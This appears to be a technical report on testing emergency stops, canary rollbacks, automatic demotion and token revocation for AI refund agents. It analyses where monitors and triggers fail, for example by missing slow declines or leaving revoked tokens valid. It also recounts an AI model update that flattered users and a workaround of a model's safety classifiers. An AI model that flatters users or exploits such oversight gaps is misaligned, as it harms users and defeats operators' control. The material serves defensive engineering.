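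Netflix has published some results from real emergencies. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of its machines to repair a security flaw. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 did not come back. Its software replaced the missing servers automatically, and viewers had no interruption. A year later, when part of Amazon's cloud failed, Netflix reported only a brief disturbance and credited its Chaos Kong exercises. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't compare Netflix with a similar company that ran no such tests, so they can't show how much the exercises contributed.

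This record is only limited support for testing an emergency stop on a live system. Netflix tests whether service continues when a machine dies, so software that immediately replaces the machine passes. An emergency stop has to prevent that kind of software from replacing what was stopped. A retailer that had used chaos engineering to perfect the recovery of crashed agents might find them very hard to stop. A failed experiment also does less harm in video streaming, where a viewer can usually press play again, than in a payment system, where it could send a payment twice.

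Since 2006, Google has run an annual disaster recovery exercise that lasts several days and covers offices and staff as well as computers. One reason for such exercises is that systems come to rely on each other without anybody planning it. The 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes an internal Google service called Chubby that failed so rarely that other teams began to assume it would always be available. If Chubby has not had enough real failures in a quarter, its operators now switch it off briefly. Testing a copy of Chubby would be unlikely to expose this problem, because other teams' live software relies on the original.

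The same book describes a test that went wrong. Engineers blocked access to a test database, one of a hundred databases, to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside Google could not reach important systems. The engineers aborted the exercise and tried to reverse the permission change, but that failed. They restored access by another method within about an hour. They had never tried the reversal in a test environment, and Google now requires thorough testing of the reversal procedure before exercises on that scale.

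The test found hidden dependencies, as its designers hoped, but it did so by causing an outage. The outage was kept to an hour because nobody argued about aborting the test and there was a second way to restore access. Revoking AI agents' credentials in a drill is much the same kind of change.

### From a discussion to a full drill

Between a test on a copy and a shutdown of everything, the retailer has several intermediate options. The table starts with the least intrusive.

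| Test | What the retailer does | Faults it can reveal | Faults it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Staff talk through an emergency around a table | Nobody has authority at night; the bank's number is out of date | Any software fault that the staff don't know about |
| Copy | Staff stop agents in a replica with invented customers | Errors in the stop's logic; a restart that pays refunds twice | Unrecorded agents; live keys, settings and load |
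| Dry run | The live stop logs what it would do, but does nothing | Agents missing from its list; a trigger that fires too often | Orders that would not arrive or take effect |
| Planted test agent | Staff stop one extra agent that sends dummy refunds | Revocation that fails or is slow; programs that revive agents | Faults that appear only with many agents or real customers |
| One customer or region | Staff stop a small group of working agents | Half-finished refunds; clerks who can't take over | Bottlenecks at full scale; different settings elsewhere |
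| Full drill | Staff stop all 500 agents | Slow revocation at scale; overloaded clerks; a rush at restart | Faults that need a real emergency, such as a simultaneous outage |

A table-top exercise is cheap enough to run every month. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that somebody must answer before ordering a shutdown, and these make a good script: where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The exercise's weakness is that staff describe the system as they believe it to be, so it can miss a mistake they all share, such as believing that the stop covers the second hosting company when it doesn't.

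A dry run can correct that belief without stopping anything. The stop prints the list of agents it would halt, and someone compares the list with the bank's record of which keys sent refunds that day. If 40 of the keys are missing from the list, the retailer has found its fault. For an automatic stop, a month of dry runs also shows how often the trigger would have fired on harmless days. But a dry run depends on a setting that tells the software not to act, and if that setting fails, the dry run becomes a full drill that nobody prepared for. The retailer should try the setting on the copy first.

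A planted test agent goes further because it uses live servers and live keys. It should start the same way as the other agents and hold the same kind of credentials, or the stop may treat it differently. Its dummy refunds go to an account that the retailer owns. Placing one at each hosting company would show whether the stop order reaches both. The retailer can then have the agent ignore the order, as the disobedient script does. A spending limit of a few cents, set at the bank, keeps the loss small if the stop fails.

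When the retailer moves on to real work, its choice of which agents to stop affects whether the test can find a fault. Suppose it stops 25 of the 500 agents, chosen at random, and the fault affects only the 40 at the second hosting company. The chance that the sample contains none of those 40 is about 12%. If the retailer instead chooses a region whose agents all run at the main hosting company, the sample is certain to miss them. Picking 20 agents from the main company and five from the second solves this problem for faults that depend on the hosting company, but unsuspected faults may depend on something else.

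A full drill is the only test on the list that strains everything at once. The retailer can reduce the harm by running it at night. If night-time traffic is a tenth of the usual rate, all 500 agents issue a total of about 12 refunds a minute, which six clerks can handle. Revoking 500 keys takes as long at night as in the day, so a night drill would expose slow revocation, but it would not show how well the stop works when the queue is crowded.

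A test near the top of the table makes sense only after the system has passed the cheaper ones. Reproducing a known software error in front of customers adds nothing, and it can be dangerous to test a system whose shutdown has a known flaw, as the Chernobyl disaster showed.

### A plan for the refund agents

Suppose the retailer has passed the earlier tests and now wants to stop 25 working agents for ten minutes. Together, these agents normally issue six refunds a minute, so the stop would affect about 60 customers. The 25 agents need their own credentials, as Trzupek advised in IT Brew, so that the other 475 keep running.

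Before the test, the team predicts in writing that refunds from the group will stop within one minute of the order, that the other agents will continue at their usual 114 refunds a minute, and that nothing will restart the group until a named manager permits it. Writing this down makes it harder to explain away a surprise, for example by deciding that a four-minute delay was acceptable all along.

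Waiting for real refunds to stop is a weak check on a group this small. If refunds arrive at random, an agent that is still running has a 9% chance of issuing none in ten minutes. So someone also tries a dummy refund with each of the 25 revoked keys, a check that doesn't depend on customer requests.

The limits for ending the test need similar care. The team might abort if refunds from the other 475 agents fall sharply. The number of these refunds per minute varies by about 11 by chance, so a limit of 10% below normal would end roughly three-quarters of ten-minute tests when nothing was wrong. A limit of 30% below normal would rarely do so. The team also aborts if any customer is paid twice, if more than 30 refunds are waiting for clerks, or if a genuine alarm sounds. It starts the test only if the system is in the state the plan describes.

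If the team aborts the test, it should not have to rush to switch the agents back on, because three clerks can handle the group's six refunds a minute for as long as necessary. The clerks log in before the test and process a few refunds, so that the team knows the fallback works. The team has also practised the restart on a copy of the system, which Google's engineers had not done with their permission change.

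If the agents keep working after the order to stop, the test has found a fault, and the team stops them by its second means, such as cutting their network connection. The team must then assume that the stop may be broken for all 500 agents until someone shows otherwise.

The observer comes from outside the team, perhaps from finance, because engineers who have promised that a stop works are poorly placed to judge an ambiguous result. The observer reads the bank's figures instead of the team's dashboard and can abort the test without anyone's agreement.

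| Time | Action | What the team expects |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The observer compares the live system with the plan; the clerks try a few refunds | No recent changes, all alarms on, fallback working |
| 10:00 | The duty manager orders the stop through the normal emergency login | The order reaches both hosting companies |
| 10:01 | The observer tries a dummy refund with each of the 25 keys | The payment service refuses all 25 |
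| 10:01 to 10:10 | The clerks take over the group's refunds | About six a minute, with no growing queue |
| 10:10 | The named manager permits the restart | No agent has restarted earlier |
| 10:20 | The observer stops one restarted agent again | The payment service refuses its new key within a minute |
| Next morning | The finance department compares the retailer's records with the bank's | Every customer paid once, and no dummy refund left over |

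The second stop, at 10:20, checks that the protection is back. Restarted agents receive new keys, so if the stop's list still contains the old ones, the test will have disabled the stop. The observer also confirms that every alarm is on and that the team has deleted any special permission created for the test. The retailer could require two people to approve any such permission, as in the Soviet plants' two-key system, and have it expire automatically at noon.

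The retailer should warn its bank beforehand, because 25 refused payments in a minute look like fraud. The duty manager also needs to know, but the retailer can leave some clerks and engineers unwarned to find out whether they notice and report that 25 agents have stopped.

### When a live test is worth the risk

A rough calculation helps with the decision. Let q be the chance that the stop has a fault that only this test would find, d the chance of an emergency before the retailer would otherwise find it, and L the extra loss if the stop then fails. On the other side, c is the certain cost of the test, s the chance that it goes wrong, and S the loss if it does. The test is worth running if

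q × d × L > c + s × S

Suppose q is 10%, d is 2%, and a failed stop would allow an hour of false refunds averaging $50 each, for a total of $360,000. Finding the fault first is worth 0.10 × 0.02 × $360,000 = $720. If the 25-agent test costs $300 in staff time and has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, its expected cost is $800, and the retailer should not run it. If practising the restart on a copy cuts the chance of that loss to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $350 and the test is worthwhile.

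All these figures are invented, and a real company would have to guess most of them too. The result depends heavily on s, which test planners are likely to underestimate. Google's engineers, for example, presumably thought that blocking one test database in a hundred was safe. The formula also adds up everyone's losses as if they fell on one person. A customer whose refund is late is helped little by a shorter emergency next month, so the retailer should at least pay for any overdraft charge the test causes.

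There is a good case for a live test when the remaining doubt is about something that exists only on the live system, the operator can confine the test to a small group, and mistakes can be reversed. The refund agents meet these conditions fairly well. A late refund can still be paid, and clerks can do the work in the meantime.

Some systems should not be stopped live for a test. If agents adjust drug doses on a hospital ward and too few nurses are available to take over, a live stop could injure someone in minutes, and no amount of evidence about the stop justifies that. The hospital would have to rely on a copy of the system, dry runs and a planted agent connected to a dummy patient. It could also test the real stop on an empty ward. A live test is also inappropriate when the only available stop shuts down everything at once, when the fallback has never worked in practice, or when a known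 fault in the stop has not been repaired.

An operator that can't interrupt its service just for a test may still have chances to test the whole emergency stop. The best is just before launch, when the agents run on the real servers with real keys but have no customers yet. Planned maintenance is another, because it interrupts the service anyway. If the retailer uses its emergency stop for these routine shutdowns, customers face no extra interruption and the duty managers get regular practice.

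## How are automatic rollback and automatic demotion tested?

An automatic rollback or demotion starts when a measurement crosses a threshold, rather than when a duty manager gives the order, as in a stop drill. A test therefore has to cover the measurement and the threshold as well as the rollback or demotion itself.

### Trying a new version on a few customers

Google's engineers have seen many outages follow new releases and now assume that every release may contain a bug, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). A canary release limits how many customers a bug can reach. Suppose the retailer installs a new version on 25 of its 500 refund agents, some at each hosting company, and leaves the old version on the other 475. Both groups handle the same mix of customers over the same hours, while a monitor counts the harmful refunds in each. If the new version's count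 reaches the trigger, software reinstalls the old version on the 25 agents. Otherwise the new version goes to 125 agents and then to all 500, with a new comparison at each step.

The monitor needs separate figures for the new and old versions. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point, which is easy to miss. Google also warns against replacing the old version all at once and comparing the results with earlier ones, because customers may behave differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

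A canary release reduces the number of customers a fault affects, but only if each step lasts long enough for trouble to show. It doesn't make the fault less likely, as Brooker (2022) points out. Chamley, of Google Cloud, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Google helped build the release software that Waze uses, so this figure is hardly neutral. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends canary releases for machine-learning models too.

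### Choosing the trigger for a rollback

Suppose harmful actions normally occur in 0.1% of refund sessions, where a session is one customer's request, and a faulty version raises this to 0.3%. Over 5,000 sessions, a good version produces five harmful actions on average and the faulty one produces 15. The actual counts vary by chance. If harmful actions are independent of one another and average m, the probability of exactly k of them is very close to

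P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The probabilities for 11 or more add up to 1.4% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 15. A trigger at 11 would roll back about one good version in 70 and catch about seven faulty versions in eight. A higher trigger would roll back fewer good versions but also catch fewer faulty ones.

| Roll back at | Good versions rolled back | Faulty versions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more harmful actions | 13% | 98% |
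| 11 or more | 1.4% | 88% |
| 14 or more | 0.07% | 64% |

To improve both figures, the retailer has to collect more sessions. With 10,000 sessions and a trigger at 19, it would roll back 0.7% of good versions and catch 99% of faulty ones.

The 25 agents handle 360 refunds an hour, so 5,000 sessions take about 14 hours. The software can act as soon as the eleventh harmful action occurs, because waiting longer gains nothing. A version that does harm in 5% of sessions would reach that count after about 220 sessions, or 37 minutes.

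The chance of a fault after a pass or an alarm depends on how often new versions are faulty. If one in 20 is faulty, a pass lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.6%, and an alarm raises it to 77%. Both figures cover only harm that the monitor can count within 14 hours. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the retailer may not find out until the right customer complains a week later. The canary can catch that fault only if the monitor counts an earlier sign of it, such as a mismatch between the name on the order and the name on the bank account.

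Adding measurements covers more kinds of harm but also causes more false alarms. Google suggests choosing the few that best reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. Twelve independent measurements that each give a false alarm 1.4% of the time would roll back about 15% of good versions. Google warns that false alarms may lead operators to ignore the canary process or switch it off.

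The retailer can test the trigger before relying on it. To measure false alarms, it installs the same old version in both groups and sees how often the comparison finds a difference. To measure detection, it releases a version with a deliberate fault that affects only dummy refunds. The fault should appear in 0.3% of sessions, the rate of harm the retailer wants to detect. Google demonstrates its method with an application set to fail 20% of requests, which almost any trigger would detect. One miss wouldn't show that the retailer's trigger is broken, since it is expected to miss 12% of versions with the 0.3% fault. Replaying recorded sessions a hundred times with different deliberate faults would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

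### What the old version needs

A rollback also fails if the old version no longer runs. A version of an agent consists of a model, its standing instructions, its tools and the harness. The retailer can store most of these itself, but it may rent the model from a developer that withdraws old models. The bank may also have changed how its payment service accepts requests. A simple weekly test is to start the old version on one server and have it complete a dummy refund.

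The old version must also be able to read the data the new one wrote. Amazon Web Services' *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how software stores or exchanges data. Suppose the retailer's old agents record refunds in dollars and the new ones record them in cents. After a rollback, an old agent could read a $50 refund, stored as 5,000, as $5,000.

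Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. At the retailer, the first release would let every agent read both formats while still writing dollars. The second would start writing cents, with a label that gives the unit. The retailer can safely undo the second release because agents from the first can already read cents. It can't then safely undo the first as well, so AWS recommends waiting between the two, usually for a few days. Engineers also check that every server has received the first release before they start the second, because a missed server, like the one that started Knight Capital's losses, could misread the new data.

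Amazon tests rollback in a copy of the live system. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, then restore the old version in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. The retailer sends its small refunds to the bank at two in the morning, so its test would take at least three nights. Amazon's early tests missed faults because the copy had only one server for each service, or because engineers updated all the servers at once. In both cases the old and new versions never ran side by side, as they do in a live release.

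Rolling back an update might not return a system to its original state, and testing often misses the rollback procedure, according to a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database quoted by Willison (2022). The DynamoDB team therefore rolls the software back on purpose before each release and checks that it still works.

The third requirement is spare capacity. If an operator replaces a third of its servers at a time, each remaining server carries one and a half times its usual load, so the servers must normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* gives a third as the usual maximum for one step. An operator can instead keep the old version running on a complete second set of servers and redirect customers to it. The switch is easy to make, but Google notes that it needs twice the resources. That is expensive for a large AI model, whose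 chips would otherwise be serving customers. The operator has to test either arrangement at the busiest hour, because a shortage of capacity may not show when traffic is low.

AWS advises considering, after a rollback in one place, a rollback in others that could have the same fault, even if they show no harm yet. The retailer's software should therefore be able to roll back its deployment at the second hosting company based on evidence from the first.

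### Rollbacks at OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

Three companies have published accounts of releases they had to reverse, and a different part of the process failed in each case.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The company explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

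The canary test was misleading in this case because people often enjoy flattery. An automatic trigger based on users' ratings would have favoured the faulty version, and a larger trial would only have made the result look more certain. OpenAI needed to measure the harm directly, for instance with a set of conversations in which a good model ought to disagree with the user.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that was too late for most of the computers that needed the rollback. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many could not restart properly to download the corrected file, so technicians had to delete the faulty one by hand.

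Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but files of this kind went to everyone at once. The company later promised to release them in stages, starting with a canary. A test of the rollback on healthy computers would have passed. To find the weakness, testers would have needed to install a file that crashed a computer and then try to send that computer the old file. The retailer could run the same test by giving a test agent a version that crashes as soon as it starts, then trying to roll it back.

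In late May 2025, Google Cloud added a new check to the software that decides whether customers' requests are within their limits, and released it in stages. The check could crash when certain fields were blank, but no data with blank fields arrived during the release, so every stage passed. On 12 June, somebody added a rule with blank fields. Google's database copied the rule around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in region after region.

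Google had built a "red button" that could turn off the new check. According to its incident report, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had used the button to turn off the check everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many programs restarted together that they overloaded the database. A canary can only reveal faults that its own traffic sets off. Google's engineers could have fed the canary a rule with blank fields and practised restarting a whole region under load.

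### How published designs reduce an agent's permissions

Rollback is little help when the old version has the same weakness as the new one, for example when a customer has tricked one agent into paying false refunds. Demotion can restrict that agent alone. Designing a demotion system means choosing the permission levels, what triggers a demotion, what happens when the monitor stops reporting, how long an agent stays at the lower level and who may restore its permissions.

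The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an open specification for companies that run agents, has four levels named after jobs, from Intern to Principal. It lists automated refunds within limits as work for the third level, Senior. *AgentCap* (2026) is a system that authorises an agent's actions while the agent runs. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) covers long-lived personal assistants and grades their authority from 0 to 4. Sato's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that sets internet standards, proposes that people make every change of authority. The table also includes two designs that appeared earlier.

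| Design | What reduces an agent's authority | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Any significant incident at the top level | Minimum time at a level, five checks and written approvals |
| *AgentCap* | A trust score that falls past a threshold | The score rises slightly after each normal outcome |
| *Incentive-Responsive Agents* | A verified incident or a sustained fall in reputation | Verified performance over several review cycles |
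| *The Digital Apprentice* | Too many human corrections, or unfamiliar input | Fewer corrections and a person's approval |
| *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* | A sudden fall in a readiness score | Three high readings in a row for each level |
| Sato | A person's decision, based on a recommendation | A person's decision, based on a recommendation |

Five of the six demote automatically, because the agent can do more harm while a person decides. Sato's approach lets a person catch mistaken demotions, but somebody has to be available. The "verified" condition in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* has a similar drawback, since the agent presumably keeps its authority until somebody or something has checked the incident. *The Agentic Company OS* does not let agents edit their own levels, but it mostly leaves open how good or bad results should change those levels.

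If a system has several separate controls on an agent, it can demote the agent in one but not in the others. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's toolkit for controlling agents with the Cloud Security Alliance's framework. It rates 18 of the 25 requirements as fully met and the other seven, including the fallback to lower autonomy, as partly met. The toolkit has several ways of reducing an agent's permissions, but no single controller that coordinates them. The toolkit also keeps its record of each agent's normal behaviour only in temporary memory. A tester should therefore restart an agent partway through a run of bad behaviour and check whether the evidence of that behaviour is still there.

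### Triggers that miss slow trouble

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* gives the clearest measurements of a demotion trigger. Its simulation combines trust, stability and risk into one score between 0 and 1 and demotes an agent if the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step. This rule immediately demoted the agent in each of 100 artificial histories in which the score fell suddenly, by 0.31 on average.

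They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 steps, and the rule acted in 4, 0 and 0 of the 100 histories, respectively. A decline of 0.31 over ten steps lowers the score by about 0.03 per step, which is too little to set off the trigger. In the ten-step decline, agents held more authority than their scores justified for an average of 18 of the 20 steps in the period of trouble, compared with less than one step after a sudden fall.

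An alternative rule reacted only after three low readings in a row. It was two steps slower after a sudden fall, but it also reacted to nearly all the slow declines. The researchers suggest combining the two rules but haven't tested the combination. All the signals were artificial and no real agent took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about real agents. However, the first rule's weakness at detecting slow declines follows from its design, and any trigger that looks only at sudden changes will share it.

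*AgentCap* can also miss problems that develop slowly. Its trust score starts at 0.8. An anomaly, such as an attempt at a forbidden action, multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent can no longer change data after the second anomaly and is placed in a sandbox after the third.

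If the anomalies instead come one at a time, with 79 normal outcomes after each, the gap between the score and 1 shrinks from 0.44 to 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹, or 0.20, so the score is back at 0.8 before the next anomaly. This agent would never be demoted, although 1.25% of its actions are anomalous. If all 500 refund agents behaved this way, the retailer would have 90 anomalous refunds an hour and no demotions. An operator could lower the 1% recovery rate or add a second trigger that counts anomalies over a week. The developers varied the settings one at a time and found that an agent went into the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the settings. Two operators of the same product could therefore have very different protection.

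Sometimes an agent should lose authority even though it has done nothing wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that its operator tested in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, so the design reduces its limits or requires human approval. Each approval also carries a number that identifies the agent's authority at the time, and the system rejects a waiting order if that authority has since changed. The retailer needs a similar rule, or refunds queued before a demotion will still go out without a clerk's approval.

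### When the monitor goes silent

A trigger that acts only when the monitor reports a problem will never act if the monitor has crashed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that permissions last only as long as an agent keeps the required trust scores. One way to apply this is to make the "act alone" permission expire every ten minutes unless the monitor renews it. If the monitor stops, all the agents drop to "act with approval".

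This is safer than doing nothing, but most refunds will be delayed when the monitor crashes, because ten clerks can approve only a sixth of the agents' refunds. The retailer could instead send only the largest sixth of refunds to clerks when the monitor goes silent, and let the agents continue with the rest for an hour. Whichever it chooses, it should switch off the monitor in a test and count how many refunds wait.

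Monitors usually send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show that they are running. AWS describes how a small change to a heartbeat can cause an outage. In its example, servers expect a heartbeat every five seconds, and an update changes the interval to ten. Servers still running the old version then treat the updated ones as down and close their connections. At the retailer, the same mistake would demote working agents. The fix is again to split the change in two, so that every server tolerates the longer wait before the heartbeat is slowed.

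### The way back up

Without a minimum time at the lower level, an agent can be demoted and restored repeatedly. At "act with approval", clerks block its bad refunds, so a monitor that counts only paid refunds detects no harm and restores the agent to the higher level. The agent then pays bad refunds again. The monitor should count all the refunds the agent proposed, including those the clerks rejected.

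The retailer can base the minimum time on how much evidence it needs. By the formula for runs of passes, after 300 refunds without an error it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agent handles about 14 refunds an hour, so this takes about 21 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% with the same confidence takes about 1,000 error-free refunds, or almost three days. The Cloud Security Alliance sets much longer periods before promotion: two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. An agent mistakenly demoted from the top level to the bottom would need at least 14 weeks to return if it had to earn each promotion again.

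Most of the designs also call for a person to be involved in restoring an agent. Under *The Digital Apprentice*, a demoted agent has to meet every promotion requirement again, and a person has to authorise the promotion again. The Cloud Security Alliance requires approval from the technical owner, the security team and the business owner for the Senior level, and also from a risk committee for the top level. Requiring the security team's agreement is sensible, because a business owner with a growing queue has a strong reason to restore the agents early. A test should include an attempt to restore an agent without the required approval.

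### Demotion in airliners

Airliners have had something like automatic demotion since the 1980s. In an Airbus, computers interpret the pilots' control inputs under sets of rules called flight-control laws. Under normal law, the computers block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. If they lose reliable data or enough equipment fails, they switch to alternate law, which removes some of these protections. Under direct law, the pilots' inputs move the control surfaces almost directly, without the protections.

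As with permission levels, engineers defined each of these laws beforehand, along with the faults that lead to it. The triggers differ because the computers switch to a lower law when they lose good information, whether or not they have made a mistake. A demoted refund agent can wait for a clerk, but an aircraft keeps flying, so the pilots have to take over the work immediately, with less protection than before.

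On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to alternate law, as designed. The pilots did not recover from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigators later called for more training in flying by hand at high altitude. The demotion worked, so the computers would have passed a test that left out the pilots. A clerk at the retailer who hasn't approved a refund for a year is a similar weak point, so a demotion test should include the clerks and measure how many bad refunds they approve.

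### Demoting a single request

Some systems demote one request at a time. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject. Perez describes how these classifiers sent requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The user still got an answer, and the next request could go to Fable 5 again.

This limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly diverted 0.5% of harmless requests (an invented figure). Out of a million harmless requests, 5,000 would get weaker answers, but no user would lose access to the stronger model for longer than one answer. The diversion is also easy to test, because a tester can send requests whose correct destination is known and record which model replies. The test set should include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about household bleach,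 and dangerous ones worded to look harmless.

The main difficulty is that users can disguise dangerous requests. Within days of Fable 5's release, somebody demonstrated a way around its safeguards, which contributed to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, and trained a new classifier to block it. A classifier that judges each request separately may also miss a dangerous task that a user has split into ten harmless-looking questions. Catching such a task requires a record of the user's earlier requests and a demotion that lasts longer than one answer.

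### Twelve wrong demotions a day

Suppose the retailer's monitor checks each of the 500 agents every hour and wrongly reports trouble in 0.1% of checks. It makes 12,000 checks a day, so it demotes 12 agents a day by mistake. If one agent a day does go wrong, only one demotion in 13 is justified. Managers would soon start restoring agents without looking into the cause.

The retailer could wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. At 12,000 checks a day, that would happen about once every 83 days. Waiting for the second alarm adds an hour's delay, during which a faulty agent issues about 14 more refunds.

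The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses a real problem. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting the problem, the average wait is 1.25 hours for one alarm and 2.8 hours for two in a row.

The errors may not be independent either. If a warehouse is late in recording its returns, refunds will look unmatched this hour and probably the next. If half of all false alarms repeated an hour later, the retailer would have about six wrong demotions a day instead of one in twelve weeks. A month of dry runs would show how often alarms repeat. *The Digital Apprentice* bases its trigger on the share of outputs that people had to correct over a longer run, so that ordinary variation doesn't promote or demote an agent.

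An operator can also respond in two stages. The first alarm might limit the agent to refunds below $20, which most customers would never notice, and the second would move it to "act with approval". This reduces the harm during the hour's wait and makes a false alarm less disruptive.

### Planting evidence of trouble

To find out whether demotion works before an agent misbehaves, the retailer has a tester fake signs of misbehavior and watch the result. If a test agent sends dummy refunds without matching returns, the test covers the monitor, the trigger and the order to demote. Entering false figures directly into the monitor is quicker but doesn't show whether the monitor picks up the agents' refunds at all.

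| What the tester plants | Correct response | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Several unmatched refunds in two successive hours | The test agent drops to "act with approval" | The monitor doesn't cover this agent |
| One unmatched refund | No demotion | The trigger is too sensitive |
| A slow rise over two weeks | Demotion once the rate passes the limit | The trigger reacts only to sudden changes |
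| Yesterday's figures in place of today's | The same response as to a silent monitor | The heartbeat continues although the data are old |
| Trouble in all 500 agents, on a copy of the system | Demotion of all 500, with the largest refunds first in the queue | The software can't handle so many changes at once |

The test agent's name and account should not mark it as a test, because the monitor must treat it like any other agent. Only the finance department needs a list of the dummy refunds, so that it can remove them from the accounts afterwards. The test is complete when the payment service refuses a request that the agent's lower level forbids.

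The people who check the agents' work also need to be tested with planted errors. *The Digital Apprentice* measures an agent partly by how often people correct it, but acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. It recommends inserting known errors from time to time. Suppose a tester gives the clerks 50 bad refunds and they reject 40. They catch about 80% of errors, so if they normally reject 1% of refunds, the true error rate is about 1.25%. If they had caught only 10, the true rate would be about 5%. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Somebody must also stop any planted refunds that the clerks approve.

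### A demotion that never fires

A year without a demotion may mean that the agents worked well, that the monitor missed their mistakes or that orders to demote were not carried out. One measure in the simulation of sudden and slow declines was stability, the share of steps in which an agent's level did not change. The rule that missed almost every slow decline scored above 99% in those tests, and a policy that never changed any level scored 100%.

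False alarms can help show whether the monitor is still working. At 12 a day, the chance of a day without any is about six in a million, provided they are independent, so one quiet day would be strong evidence that the monitor is broken. Demotion requires two alarms in a row, and the chance of twelve weeks without a false demotion is more than a third, so a gap that long is little evidence of a fault. The retailer should therefore record every alarm, including those that lead to no demotion, and investigate when they stop.

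## How can an operator prove that a permission change took effect?

To demote an agent from "act alone" to "act with approval", the retailer's software edits an entry in a settings database, but that edit doesn't block refunds by itself. Requests are allowed or refused at what engineers call enforcement points. The retailer has several, including the harness at each hosting company and the payment service's servers. The demotion has taken effect only when every route through them blocks unapproved refunds.

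A permission change can take a while to take effect, because many enforcement points don't look up the current setting for every request. Some keep a cache of recent answers and reuse them for several minutes. Large cloud services hold copies of the settings on many servers, and both Amazon and Google warn customers that a permission change takes time to reach them all. Other enforcement points accept an access token, which a login service issues to the agent. Whoever holds the token gets in until it expires. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey from a company that sells security for agents, only 34% of organisations said they check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action.

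### Why a revoked token may still work

Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how software can request that the login service cancel a token, and explains why the result depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the payment service has to check with the login service what each one allows, and it detects a cancellation at the next request. Other tokens contain the agent's permissions and an expiry time, with a digital signature that the payment service can check by itself. This saves a message each time, but the payment service will accept a cancelled token until it expires, unless the login service has another way to notify it.

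An agent may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer than an access token and lets the agent obtain new ones. Cancelling the refresh token prevents renewals, but the agent's existing access token may keep working. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the German security company ERNW, reports that ordinary access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, can keep working for up to 90 minutes after the cancellation.

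The reply to a cancellation request is also poor evidence. Under the standard, the login service returns the same success code whether it has cancelled a token or received an invalid one. If the retailer's script mistakenly dropped the last character of every token, it would receive 500 success codes while the real tokens kept working. The standard also forbids software from using a token after receiving that code, but this rule works only if the agent obeys it.

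### How many refunds get through

Suppose all 500 agents start paying false refunds at once. The monitor takes 20 seconds to detect the problem, the demotion rule takes 10 seconds to decide, and tokens last 300 seconds. In the worst case, every agent renewed its token just before the demotion, so the refunds continue for 330 seconds. At two a second, 660 get through. With 30-second tokens, the total is 60 seconds and 120 refunds. In general, if refunds go out at a rate r, detection takes d, the decision takes c and a token lasts L, the largest number that can get through is

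r × (d + c + L)

If the agents renewed their tokens at different moments, the tokens have half their life left on average. The operator can then expect 360 refunds with 300-second tokens and 90 with 30-second tokens.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce only L. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Delinea in which respondents often took a day or longer to detect an agent that had accessed data outside its scope. If the retailer took a day to notice false refunds, 172,800 would already have gone out, and how long a token lasts would make little difference to the total.

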